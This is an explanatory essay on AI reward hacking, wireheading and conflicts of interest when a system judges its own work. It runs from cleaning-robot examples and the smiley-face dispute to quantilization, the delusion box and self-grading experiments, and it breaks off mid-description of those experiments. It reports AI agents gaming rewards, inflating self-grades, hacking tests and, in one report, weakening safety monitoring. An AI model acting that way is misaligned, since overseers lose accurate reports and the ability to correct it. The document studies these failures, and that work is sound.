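# When the System That Pursues a Goal Also Decides What Counts as Its Target

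## How judging and acting come to be combined in one system

An AI system that pursues a goal needs some test of when it has reached that goal. A person or a separate program can apply the test. Quite often, though, the system applies the test to its own work or has some influence over whoever applies it, and it can then pass the test by changing the verdict without doing the work.

An office-cleaning robot, for example, might have a camera and a detector, a program that sorts the camera's images into "clean" and "dirty". The robot stops when the detector outputs "clean". The *actor* is the part that chooses what to do, such as where to drive and what to wipe. The *judge* is whatever decides whether the result meets the goal, here the detector. The *intended target* is what the owner wants, an office without dirt. The *implemented target* is what the judge actually accepts, here any camera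 image that the detector sorts as clean.

An image with no visible mess can come from a scrubbed floor or a covered lens. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) makes this point with a fictional cleaning robot. If the robot is rewarded for not seeing any mess, it might close its eyes, cover the mess with something opaque, or hide from people who could tell it about new messes. No part has to malfunction, because the detector may judge every image correctly while the actor controls which images it receives.

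Language models show something similar in a simulated garden. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted a set of small grid games into text and kept two scores: the reward that the agent observes and a hidden score for what the designers intended. In the tomato-watering game, GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 on the observed score and 3.41 on the hidden one, which is consistent with an agent exploiting its own observations. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both. The prompts did not state the goal, so part of the gap may come from models not knowing it. In a boat-racing game, stating the goal raised Qwen3-235B-Instruct's hidden score from −9.06 to 21.96, still well below the 48.42 that a sister model reached without being told the goal.

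### Where the reward comes from

Developers train many of these systems by reinforcement learning. The system tries actions, receives a number called the *reward* for the results, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) divides the work into building an agent that is good at getting reward and building a process that gives reward for the right things.

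The rules of a board game can supply the reward, but no rule does so for "a helpful answer", and people are too slow and expensive to score every answer that training produces. So developers collect human choices between pairs of answers and train a second network, called a *reward model*, to predict them. It takes a question and an answer and returns a number. A cheaper option is an *LLM judge*, a large language model prompted to score or compare answers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that an LLM judge changes the actor's target to one model's approximation of human values, including its blind spots. For mathematics and code, developers can use automatic checkers such as unit tests, which are small programs that run the code and compare its output with the expected output. But even an automatic checker, if it reads only the final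 answer, gives the same score to a valid derivation and an invented one that reach the same answer.

Checking whether any of these judges is right requires *ground truth*, a measure of success that the actor cannot influence and that everyone treats as correct. In the office example, it could be an inspector who comes at night with a torch. Ground truth is usually impractical to consult at every step, which is why the judge is needed. Training instead uses a proxy, or stand-in. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) lists common ones: user ratings for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and passing tests for working code. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises developers to log the real task metrics separately from the training reward so that they can at least see any gap between the two.

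### Ordinary error and conflict of interest

A detector in poor light will make ordinary errors, calling some dirty floors clean and some clean floors dirty, whether or not anything depends on the answer. A conflict of interest arises when a system's verdict sets its own reward. Its mistakes then lean toward the verdict that earns more reward, so it passes too many dirty floors as clean and rarely fails a clean one. The number of mistakes does not distinguish the two cases, because a system with no conflict of interest may still be very inaccurate, and one with a conflict may be able to tell clean floors from dirty ones.

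Researchers can test whether a conflict of interest biases a judge by keeping the items, instructions and judge the same and changing only whether the verdict affects the reward. Any bias that is present when the verdict doesn't affect the reward is ordinary error, and any additional bias when it does comes from the conflict. Africa and Ting (2026) ran this comparison on models that grade their own answers in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*

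The nearest human counterpart is a field experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Under the existing system, each plant chose and paid the auditor who measured its pollution. Independent technicians repeated the measurements and found that 29% of these audits falsely put a reading below the legal limit, often just below it. For half the plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat fee from a central pool. Auditors at those plants were 80% less likely to report false compliance. The improvement held for auditors who worked in both groups at once, so incompetence cannot explain the false readings. This test is less clean than the one above because the reform also introduced random re-measurement and, in the second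 year, pay for accuracy, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of these changes.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) also offers a way to look for a conflict before running the system. It represents the system as a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. An agent can gain from controlling a quantity only if a chain of arrows leads from that quantity to the agent's reward, so removing every chain from the verdict to the reward removes the incentive to distort the verdict. A chain shows only that distorting the verdict could benefit the agent, not that it does or that the agent is able to do it.

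Telling a judge about stakes differs from giving it a stake in the result. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three LLM judges rate the same 1,520 answers as safe or unsafe, varying one sentence about what the scores would mean for the model under evaluation. One judge flagged 33.1% of the subtly harmful answers under neutral instructions and 23.3% after reading that high scores would lead to the model's deployment to millions of users. Judges also tended to be more lenient when the sentence said the model could be retrained or shut down. The judges themselves stood to gain nothing, and the prospect of wide deployment ought, if anything, to make a careful judge stricter. So this looks like ordinary error, a bias triggered by wording. To detect a conflict of interest, an experimenter has to change the judge's actual reward while keeping the wording the same.

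### Three routes to a wrong verdict

One route is search, in which the actor tries many things, keeps what the judge accepts, and eventually finds cases the judge gets wrong, such as dust the same colour as the carpet. The actor needs only a steady supply of verdicts, not access to the judge's workings or a plan to deceive it. Rogero recounts how OpenAI built a reward model to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" personality. The reward model happened to score answers higher when they mentioned goblins and similar creatures, and training reinforced such mentions. The company then trained new models on the resulting answers, until several versions of ChatGPT had a fixation on goblins. Such a judge would pass the test for conflict of interest, because it gives the same answer the same score whatever the score is used for. The results become skewed because the actor sends the judge more and more of the answers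 that the judge overrates.

Another route is to influence the verdict, which does require a channel to the judge's code, inputs or output. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that stops driving after finding a bug in its GPS receiver that lets it appear to be at its destination. If the judge is a person, the system can use persuasion or concealment. It can also change the facts being judged. In an example from Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, a question-answering system that people trust is rewarded for correct predictions. It predicts that a company will go bankrupt within the week, investors take fright, and the company fails. The judge is right to mark the prediction correct, but the prediction caused the failure.

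The remaining route is an error that actor and judge share. Suppose the robot uses the same detector to guide its cleaning and to check the result. If the detector misses a stain, the robot will leave it on the floor and still pass the inspection. Nobody searched for this error or interfered with anything, yet the robot collects its reward, and training strengthens whatever it did. Adding judges gives only limited protection. Amodei and colleagues suggest combining several reward functions to make them harder to exploit, but concede that some bad behaviours may still score well on all of them. Wang and colleagues add that when actor and judge adapt to each other over repeated training, they often end up with the same blind spots instead of removing them.

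### Reward hacking, tampering and Goodhart's law

*Reward hacking* means scoring well with the judge without doing what the designer intended. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) calls a proxy "unhackable" if raising the expected score on it can never lower the expected true score. In the paper's example of a cleaning robot, a clean attic is worth 1, a clean bedroom 1.5 and a clean kitchen 3, but the proxy gives one point per room. Cleaning the attic and the bedroom scores 2 points and is worth 2.5, while cleaning only the kitchen scores 1 point and is worth 3. The proxy ranks the two plans in the wrong order, so a robot can raise its score by doing a worse job. If the kitchen were worth 2, any two rooms would beat any single room on both measures, and counting rooms would do no harm. But the paper shows that leaving terms out of a reward, or ignoring fine distinctions, usually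 produces a proxy that a system can hack.

*Tampering* is reward hacking that alters the judge, its inputs or its output. When the actor controls its own reward signal, this is usually called *wireheading*, after experiments in which rats with electrodes in the brain's pleasure centre stimulated themselves and neglected food. Usage varies, and Everitt, Hutter and colleagues distinguish tampering from "gaming" a badly written reward. The boundary is not sharp, since a robot changes what its detector sees even when it turns its head in normal operation, but taping a picture over the lens goes outside what the designer allowed for. The distinction still matters when choosing a fix. A better description of the goal can fix ordinary hacking, but Africa and Ting argue that to prevent wireheading, the designer has to keep the reward signal out of the actor's control.

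Goodhart's law explains why proxies that looked fine beforehand fail in use. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" once someone relies on it for control. Amodei and colleagues give the example of an office-cleaning robot. Cleaning well normally uses a lot of bleach, so a designer rewards bleach consumption, and the robot pours bleach down the drain. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind the law. The proxy can be only loosely related to the goal, as when a team chooses basketball players by height alone. Strong optimization can push into extreme cases where the old relation no longer holds. The proxy and goal can also be correlated without one causing the other, like bleach use and cleanliness. The fourth mechanism is adversarial and includes tampering, because the actor manipulates the proxy itself. *Scaling Laws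 for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) set this last mechanism aside because its models were too weak for it. That reason no longer holds, since Rogero reports agents that hack the tests meant to check their work.

### Four arrangements, from close to distant

Judging and acting are most closely combined in *self-grading*, in which a model scores its own output. If that score is also the reward, the model doesn't have to search for a high-scoring answer, because it can give any answer the top score. Many training methods use self-assessment without going that far, for instance by having a model criticize and revise its drafts.

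A slightly more separate arrangement uses a second copy of the same model as the judge, with its own instructions and no part in the work. The actor can no longer get full marks simply by writing them down, but the judge has the same weights (the numbers set in training) and so probably the same blind spots. It may also show *self-preference*, rating its own model's outputs higher than their quality warrants. The arrangement is common in evaluation. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and two other models serve as judges and are also among the models tested. Each applies the same scoring instructions to its own runs as to the other models' runs.

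A separately trained reward model is more independent of the actor, because it has its own weights and gains nothing from a high score. If the developer also keeps the actor away from the reward model's code and data, the main way left to exploit it is search, and training involves a lot of search. Some shared error remains, because the reward model learns the preferences of the people who labelled its examples, including any tendency to mistake length for quality.

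When an agent reports to a human user, the judge and the actor share no weights, so by that measure they are completely separate. But if the user does not check the work, their only evidence is what the agent wrote. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) describes the same problem for automatic evaluators. If an agent writes that the metrics improved, an evaluator confined to the agent's own session cannot verify it. The paper's design therefore gives a separate evaluator its own access to the database, the version history and the web analytics. A user who reads only the closing message has none of these, so in practice the agent supplies the verdict almost as directly as a model that grades itself. This is a conflict of interest if the developer then trains on the user's approval.

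## Searching for whatever the classifier accepts

An actor can search for a judge's mistakes even when it can't tamper with the judge and the judge's rule never changes. Researchers have disagreed since at least 2006 about how much damage this search alone can do. That year, two of them argued over an AI that would be rewarded for human happiness, as read from people's faces.

### A reward for smiles

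In 2001, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed building machines whose basic emotion is love for humans. Relatively simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire this ability into more complex machines to reward them when people are happy and penalise them when they are not.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute, an AI risk nonprofit, used this proposal in a draft book chapter as an example of technical failure. Richard Loosemore's *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* quotes Yudkowsky's definition of the term, which is code that runs exactly as written but does not do what its author expects. A network that has learned to tell smiling faces from frowning ones might classify a tiny picture of a smiley face as a real smile. If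 a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, took its reward from that network, it might fill the galaxy with molecular smileys.

Hibbard (2006) replied in an email to Yudkowsky that anyone who could build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser of human expressions that was more accurate than any living person and would not be fooled by smileys. His public *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) calls the scenario contradictory because it requires an AI smart enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a face. People still make this objection. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) recounts the dispute and cites Hibbard and others for the view that reducing happiness to a count of smileys is hardly a sign of intelligence.

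Yudkowsky answered by email (2006), and at greater length in *Magical Categories* (2008), that telling two things apart is a different task from classifying them. Any program can tell two images apart by checking whether their pixels match. Classifying them means deciding which images belong together, and the pixels alone don't determine that. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2 to the power of 65,536 possible images. The number of ways to sort those images into smiles and non-smiles is 2 to the power of *that* number. Each labelled example rules out half of the remaining sorting rules, so any realistic number of examples still leaves a vast number of rules that fit them all.

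Suppose the training examples are three smiles, marked yes, and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car, marked no. The rules "a smile on a human face" and "a smile, or anything shaped like one" both fit every label. They disagree only about things like molecular smileys, which never appeared in training because the young AI had no means of making them. How the AI generalises determines which rule it learns, and more computing power does not by itself make it generalise as its designers would. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a story, which he says may not be true, about a US Army network that learned to spot camouflaged tanks. It classified 100 new photographs perfectly, then did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. All the tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognise that difference instead of the tanks.

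Hibbard gave his best reply in a later email. He argued that people agree closely enough about categories to understand one another, so an AI rewarded for agreeing with them would learn the human consensus, which clearly rules out molecular smileys. By then he had replaced hard-wired recognition with a 2004 design that used two learning processes. One keeps learning to recognise people and their happiness, with human agreement as its reward, and the other learns how to act. Yudkowsky thought this only moved the problem, because the AI might now build tiny speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!", and somebody would still have to specify what counts as agreement.

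Hibbard was right about what a capable system would come to know. When a commenter asked a current language model about the smiley case years later, it gave the answer a person would give. But in the 2001 design, only the actor gains that knowledge, and the judge determines the reward. Simple machines first learn the judge's rule and engineers then freeze it, so the actor can become much more capable while the judge does not. Even if the actor understands that nobody wanted smileys, its reward will be the same. Yudkowsky's first reply (2006) argues that the AI does not receive its code to look over and hand back if it does the wrong thing, because the AI *is* the code. The charge of contradiction works only against a design in which the judge keeps up with the actor. Hibbard's later proposal aims for such a design but doesn't show how to achieve it.

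Better recognition would also leave a separate problem unsolved. *Magical Categories* supposes that Hibbard gets a perfect smile detector. While the AI is weak, it can produce smiles only by pleasing people. Once it is strong enough, it can surgically fix human faces into permanent smiles, and the detector will correctly report them. The fault is in using smiles to stand for happiness. Hibbard eventually conceded something close to this in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), where he wrote that the AI would increase its reward by modifying humans to make them easier to satisfy. He still rejected the smiley argument and called it moot.

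### Picking the best of *n* plans

Hibbard asked for a recogniser more accurate than a person. But accuracy is an average over the tested cases, and an actor searching for cases the recogniser accepts does not send it a typical sample. A small calculation shows how much this can matter.

An actor draws *n* plans at random, a judge scores them, and the actor carries out the one with the highest score. An ordinary plan's score is the sum of its true value and the judge's error, which are independent draws from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). One plan in 1,000 fools the judge and always scores highest, but its true value is 0, the same as the average plan.

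In the first case, none of the *n* plans fools the judge. True value and error each contribute a variance of 1 to the score, so on average half of any score is true value, and the score's standard deviation is √2, or about 1.414. The largest of *n* standard normal numbers averages about 1.54 for *n* = 10, 2.51 for 100, 3.24 for 1,000 and 3.85 for 10,000. Multiplying by 1.414 gives the average top score, and halving that gives the average true value of the chosen plan, which for ten plans is 1.54 × 1.414 ÷ 2, or 1.09.

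The next factor is the chance that the actor draws no fooling plan. Each plan is safe with probability 0.999, so all *n* are safe with probability 0.999 to the power *n*. If the draw includes even one fooling plan, the actor picks it and gets a true value of 0. The expected true value is therefore the product of the two middle columns.

| Plans considered | Average true value if no plan fools the judge | Chance that no plan fools the judge | Expected true value |
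|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 99.0% | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 90.5% | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 36.8% | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.005% | 0.0001 |

The best stopping point is around 130 plans. Searching further makes the result worse while the winning score keeps rising, so anyone who watches only the score will think the result is improving. Researchers have measured similar declines in trained reward models.

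Even if the judge made no errors on ordinary plans, the expected value at 1,000 plans would rise only from 0.84 to 1.19, and at 10,000 it would still be practically zero. Long searches do badly because the judge's rare mistakes score so high. If fooling plans got ordinary scores, one of them would win only once in 1,000 searches, however long the search, and searching more would keep raising the expected value. So the example assumes the worst about the judge's largest errors. But it also assumes that fooling plans are worth 0, which makes them useless rather than harmful. If they were worth −10, the expected value at 1,000 plans would be about −5.5.

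### Turner's case against maximising a grade

Alex Turner and Garrett Baker (2022), in *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, argue that a whole family of AI designs has this flaw built in. In these designs an actor proposes plans, a "grader" (their word for the judge) rates them, and a high rating is the actor's main or only aim. Their example is an AI that should make as many diamonds as possible. The argument has four premises:

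1. If training goes exactly to plan, the actor aims at high grades. Diamonds matter to it only so far as they raise the grade.
2. The actor can choose among an enormous number of plans, because the number grows exponentially with the length of the plan.
3. Some of these plans would get a very high grade without producing diamonds, because nobody will manage to build a grader that is right about every possible plan.
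4. A capable enough actor will find those plans, and will prefer them to honest plans that score lower.

A more capable actor therefore eventually makes fewer diamonds. The authors think the problem is just as hard when the goal is petting dogs or planting flowers, so the complexity of human values cannot be the cause. They also reject the hope that a grader will stay ahead of the actor because checking a plan is easier than inventing one. They say this advantage disappears when the actor knows how the grader works and designs plans to defeat it.

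The argument concerns what the finished agent is trying to do, so it does not rule out using grades in training. It also holds when the agent cannot tamper with the grader. The grader could be a rule such as "how highly would Albert Einstein rate this plan?", with no physical Einstein to bribe. In a follow-up, *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* (2022), Turner concedes that a rule leaves nothing to exploit if it gives 1 to a single exactly described way of sitting on a chair and chewing gum, and 0 to everything else. Turner's claim is about plans that the designers could not have written down themselves, which are the plans they would want a very capable AI for.

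Premise 3 is the weakest. Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter, but these are personal estimates. Some commenters also pointed out that a grader can be wrong about some plans as long as this particular actor cannot find its mistakes. The table supports them when the actor considers few plans. An actor that considers ten loses almost nothing to the one in 1,000 that fools the judge.

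Turner's alternative is an agent that values diamonds directly. To explain the difference, Turner and Baker imagine a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about her *evaluation* of how hard he works. He would work hard at first, but as he got to know her better he would discover that she has a crush on the gym teacher and, without realising it, rates plans more highly when they involve time near the gym. A much cleverer son would look for any argument or string of symbols that made her approval rise sharply. She could instead make him care about working hard. He might still misjudge what that requires, but he would have no reason to look for ways to fool his mother or himself.

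*Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading* (Turner, 2022) describes values as influences on decisions, including decisions about what to think about next. On this account, an agent that values diamonds can predict that searching for plans that merely *look* full of diamonds will leave it with fewer diamonds, so its values steer it away from searching that way. To produce such an agent, Turner suggests taking a model that has already learned a lot about the world and rewarding it when it collects diamonds.

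Commenters replied that the mismatch between target and verdict remains, but now lies between the designer and the agent instead of between the grader and the actor. Suppose the designer sometimes mistakes pictures of diamonds for real ones during training and rewards the agent for them. The agent may then directly value pictures. Or suppose the thought behind the agent's successes was "this will make pretty, transparent rocks". The agent may then directly value transparent rocks and fill the universe with clear quartz. The designer would see this as an edge case that the training failed to exclude, but for the agent it would be an excellent way to get what it values.

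Defenders of Turner answered that a grader design needs both the grader's rule and the actor's aim to be right, while the direct design needs only one thing to go right. The critics replied that one large error can be worse than two small ones.

In the plan-selection example, a grade-maximiser takes the plan with the top score, so every increase in its ability moves it further down the table. An agent that considers three plans and picks the one it likes best has only a 0.3% chance of meeting a plan that fools it. It is safe mainly because it searches so little, which also keeps its expected value to just 0.60. To do better without more search, it needs a source that mostly suggests good plans, and training has to supply that source. Turner is right that this agent has no incentive to hunt for its own mistakes. But if its concept of a diamond includes quartz, the habit of avoiding self-deception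 doesn't protect it, because it checks its plans against that concept and accepts quartz without deceiving itself.

So Turner's argument gives a good reason not to make a high grade the agent's goal, but it does not show that an agent with direct values will stay on the *intended* target. That depends on how closely the concept the agent learned matches the designer's. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) makes a more modest claim that this objection does not affect. A main system is more likely to exploit a helper model that supplies its training signal than one whose output has little to do with the main system's goal, such as a tool that only inspects the main system's inner workings.

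### A typical face and the highest-scoring face

Current systems offer some evidence about how well AI can learn a concept. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, uses human faces as an example. Yudkowsky had argued that human values are fragile, because leaving out a single component, such as our dislike of boredom, would make the future almost worthless. Grace answers that faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose no longer looks like a face, yet image generators don't leave out noses. Almost none of the faces on a website of computer-generated portraits looked structurally odd, although Grace once saw one made of neon green goo. People make such omissions when they work from memory, as when a child draws a face without a nose or someone writes down human values and leaves out boredom. A system that learns from a lot of data makes smaller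 mistakes. If AI learned Grace's values as well as it has learned faces, Grace thinks it could plausibly carry them out better than Grace does.

Critics replied that nobody had asked the generator for the *most* face-like image possible. A face generator samples from a distribution of images close to the photographs it learned from, so it might produce one green face among many normal ones. A maximiser searches for the image that a face detector scores highest, so it will choose a strange image over every normal face if the strange one scores higher. DeepDream, an early image program that strengthened whatever a network detected, produced nightmarish pictures.

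Others objected that this comparison is unfair, because a generator asked for its single most probable face produces an ordinary one. That face maximises how typical the image is, though, while the critics had in mind maximising a detector's score. A stronger version of the objection is that an AI could plan the way generators make pictures, by sampling realistic plans and favouring those that score well. The critics granted that staying close to realistic examples prevents the nightmare images. But they thought it would also prevent an AI from doing anything very different from what people have done before, and many of the results people want from advanced AI would be new.

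In terms of the earlier example, Grace's evidence concerns how often errors occur when someone draws a single plan. An error rate of one in 1,000 is impressive, but it is compatible with complete failure at *n* = 10,000, so the evidence is of little use for predicting what happens when an actor searches hard for the highest score. It does count against one doubt raised in *Magical Categories*, about whether labelled examples could convey a complicated category at all, because image and language models have learned many such categories from examples. Some commenters added that they had only ever doubted whether an advanced AI would act on human values, not whether it would understand them.

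### Goals widen a category and prohibitions narrow it

Search also favors errors in a particular direction. An actor whose goal is to make people smile gains when more things count as smiles, so it looks for things that the judge accepts as smiles but the designer would not. An actor prohibited from harming people instead gains when fewer things count as harm, or fewer beings count as people, so it looks for harmful acts that the judge allows. With a fixed judge, the actor can only exploit the errors that favor it, but an actor that interprets the rule for itself can also move the category's boundary.

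Different goals can lead an AI to widen or narrow the same category. An AI that should make people happy may widen "person" to include what *Magical Categories* describes as a tiny agent with a happiness counter set to a googolplex, an astronomically large number. If the AI must not kill people, it may narrow the category where its edges are unclear. Yudkowsky's example is Terri Schiavo, an American woman whose severe brain damage led to a long legal fight over whether to end her life support. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach an AI how to decide her case, because nobody then was breathing with a brain in that condition.

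Hibbard had noticed these pressures in 2006, when he listed conditions for a fairer test of his idea. If the AI adds up everyone's happiness, it can raise the total by increasing the number of people, so he suggested something like an average. Because an AI can raise an average by killing unhappy people, he also proposed that it keep counting the dead, at the maximally unhappy value. Each condition removes one way to raise the score by changing who counts. Yudkowsky dismissed the list as rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*.

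An actor that wants to get on with a task gains from reading permissions broadly, because each permission is an exception to a prohibition. In October 2026, ABC News reported that OpenAI had described two cases in which its AI agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

### Accepting only typical cases

One remedy is to teach the judge a *conservative concept*, which accepts a case only if it closely resembles the accepted examples in every respect the judge can measure. Ordinary training instead finds a rule that fits the examples and extends it freely to new cases. A conservative smile detector would accept only smiles on normal-sized faces made of skin and attached to living people, because every smile in its training data was like that. It would reject the molecular smiley even if nobody had anticipated it. Turner's chair-and-gum rule is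 the extreme case, since it accepts exactly one thing. For a prohibition, the judge must treat unfamiliar cases as forbidden until someone clears them.

The gain can be large. Suppose a conservative judge rejects 99 of every 100 plans that would have fooled the original judge but keeps the ordinary plans. Then one plan in 100,000 still fools it, and an actor that considers 1,000 plans gets an expected value of 2.27 instead of 0.84. The expected value still collapses, but only after about a hundred times as much search.

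A real judge, however, would not keep all the ordinary plans. The best plans may well be unusual, and a judge that accepts only what resembles past successes will reject a new kind of medicine along with the smileys. It will also reject some harmless variation, such as the smile of someone whose face is partly paralysed. And it can accept a case that is typical in everything it measures but badly wrong in something it doesn't, such as a surgically fixed smile on a living human face. Turner and Baker raise this sort of problem about filters in general. They argue that giving suspicious plans the lowest possible score amounts to writing a better grading rule, and that a separate check for exploits can have exploits of its own. A conservative concept makes errors take longer to find, which helps most when the actor's search is also limited.

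### Limiting the search

The other remedy leaves the judge unchanged and limits how hard the actor optimises. The simplest version, *satisficing*, accepts any plan whose score passes a threshold. Turner and Baker object that a plan drawn at random from those above a high threshold might still be a disaster, since plans that fool the judge also pass.

*Quantilization* limits the risk that the actor picks a plan that fools the judge. The designer first chooses a base distribution, a source of plans that is reasonably safe when nobody optimises, such as the plans a competent person might propose. The judge ranks plans from this source, and the actor picks at random from the top slice, say the best 1%, instead of taking the winner. This makes any given plan at most 100 times likelier than it was in the base distribution. If one in 1,000 plans in the base distribution fools the judge, the actor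 picks such a plan at most 10% of the time. This limit holds even if all the fooling plans score at the very top and nobody knows which plans they are.

With the numbers from the earlier example, choosing from the top 10% of plans gives an expected true value of 1.23. Choosing from the top 1% gives 1.72, slightly above the best value for any fixed number of plans. At the top 0.2%, half the plans are fooling plans, and the value falls to 1.19. At the top 0.1%, all of them are, and the value is 0. Unlike the figures in the table, these values do not get worse as the actor generates plans faster, because each top slice stays the same fraction of all plans.

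By doing this, the designer gives up the very best plans. With no fooling plans, the top 1% would average only 1.88 in true value, while the best of 10,000 plans averages 2.72. A competitor who searches harder will get higher scores, and perhaps better results for a while. The designer must also choose the slice without knowing how common fooling plans are. If the true rate were one in 100 rather than one in 1,000, the top 1% would contain only fooling plans.

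Turner and Baker ask where the base distribution should come from, and whether a suitable slice exists if the base gives every possible plan equal weight. Almost all such plans are meaningless sequences of actions. Plans that work might be rarer among them than plans that fool the judge, in which case no choice of slice would help. A base of plans that resemble human ones is safer, but it limits the actor to the better plans that people might have proposed anyway.

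## Training a model on its own grades

A model that assigns its own grades can score well without searching for a grader's mistakes. Theorists worked out what an ideal agent would do in this position years before anyone trained a language model on its own grades. So far, real models have exploited the position less fully than an ideal agent would, and how far they go depends largely on what the training reinforces.

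### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau imagined giving agents a *delusion box*, a device that sits between the world and an agent's senses. At each step, the agent chooses an action in the world and a program for the box, which can rewrite whatever the agent is about to observe. At first the box passes everything through unchanged. The agents have unlimited computing power and always pick the action with the highest expected value, so any failure comes from what they are built to maximise, not from poor reasoning.

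A reward-maximising agent receives its reward as part of what it observes, so it can program the box to show the top reward, 1, at every step. Ring and Orseau calculate how sure the agent must be that the box exists before it does this. If *p* is the probability it assigns to the box existing and *r* is the average reward from honest work, using the box is worth at least *p*. Ignoring it is worth at most *pr* + (1 − *p*), which assumes full reward if there is no box. The first value exceeds the second once *p* is greater than 1/(2 − *r*). An agent that earns 0.5 from honest work will therefore use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure the box exists, and one that earns 0.9 will use it by the time it is 91% sure.

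Replacing reward with another aim doesn't necessarily help. An agent that recognises its goal from its observations will program the box to show the goal achieved. An agent that tries to predict its observations will program the box to produce something trivially predictable. Both then stop observing the world, whereas the reward-maximiser can overwrite only the reward and keep observing everything else. In a version where the world can also alter the agent's code, the reward-maximiser behaves like an agent whose only aim is to survive, because only damage to its code could stop the reward. Of the four agents that Ring and Orseau compare, only the one built to gain knowledge avoids relying on the box, because it learns nothing about the outside world from a sequence it programmed itself.

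### Changing the rule or changing its inputs

Everitt and colleagues distinguish two ways such an agent might tamper with its reward. *Reward function tampering* changes the rule that turns information about the world into a reward, for instance by editing its code or interfering with the feedback that trains it. *Input tampering* leaves the rule alone and gives it false information. The delusion box is an extreme case of input tampering.

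They illustrate both with a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants to reward diamonds and penalise rocks. In one version, the agent can step on two special tiles that switch the value of a rock or a diamond between −1 and +1. An agent that maximises its observed reward sets both to +1 and collects everything. In another version, the special tiles add a fake rock or diamond to the agent's field of view. The agent fills its view with fake diamonds and walks to the goal area, where the reward rule, which is still correct, counts them as real.

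An agent that ranks its plans by its current reward rule gains no reward from rewriting the rule later, but it can still feed the current rule fake diamonds. To prevent this kind of input tampering, Hibbard proposed computing the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. An agent that knows it has covered its lens with pictures does not believe it has more diamonds. This approach requires an accurate model of the world, but *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* argues that an agent without one has simpler problems than wireheading, such as shooting itself while drying its hair because it mistook a pistol for a hair dryer.

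A language model that grades itself can fall into both categories. It supplies the input directly when its reward is the number it writes. If the same weights produce both the answers and the grades, training on the answers can also change the grading rule.

### The dominance lemma

The calculation for the delusion box includes the agent's doubt about whether the box exists. Africa and Ting remove that doubt and prove a stronger result. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent multiplies a reward *t* steps away by γ^*t*, where the *discount factor* γ is at least 0 and below 1. A higher γ means a more patient agent. One action, *w*, is always available and always gives an observed reward of 1. Actions that affect the reward only by doing the task give at most *r* on average, where *r* is below 1.

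An agent that chooses *w* at every step collects 1 + γ + γ² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − γ). No strategy can beat this, because no reward exceeds 1. Now suppose the agent takes a task action first and does as well as possible afterwards. It gets at most *r* at once and at most γ/(1 − γ) from all later steps. The advantage of *w* is therefore at least

1/(1 − γ) − *r* − γ/(1 − γ) = 1 − *r*.

With *r* = 0.8 and γ = 0.9, *w* is worth 10 and the task action at most 9.8. The agent can return to *w* at the next step, so taking the task action once loses only the difference in reward for that step. The discount factor cancels out of this comparison, so a more patient agent still has no reason to work honestly. If it worked honestly at every step, its total would be at most 8.

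When a model grades itself, each action consists of an answer and a grade between 0 and 1, and the grade is the reward. Any answer with a grade of 1 counts as *w*. A model that grades honestly but is sometimes wrong averages less than 1, so inflating its grades earns more reward.

The lemma identifies the best strategy but doesn't show that a given training run will find it. It also predicts inflated grades but not bad answers, because a good answer with a grade of 1 earns the same reward as a bad answer with a grade of 1. The reward therefore gives the model no incentive to make its answers better or worse.

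### What happened when the grade was the reward

Africa and Ting trained two fairly small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: labelling film reviews as positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. For the summaries, ground truth was ROUGE, a score for how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. After each round, training made the model's output more likely if its reward was above a running average and less likely if its reward was below it.

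The runs differed in whether the model graded its own answers and whether the grade became its reward. In the *Control* condition, the model only answered, and its reward came from the ground truth. In *Honest*, it also graded its answer, but the reward still came from the ground truth and the grade had no effect. In *Selfgrade*, it answered and then graded its answer using the same grading prompt as in *Honest*, and the grade became the reward.

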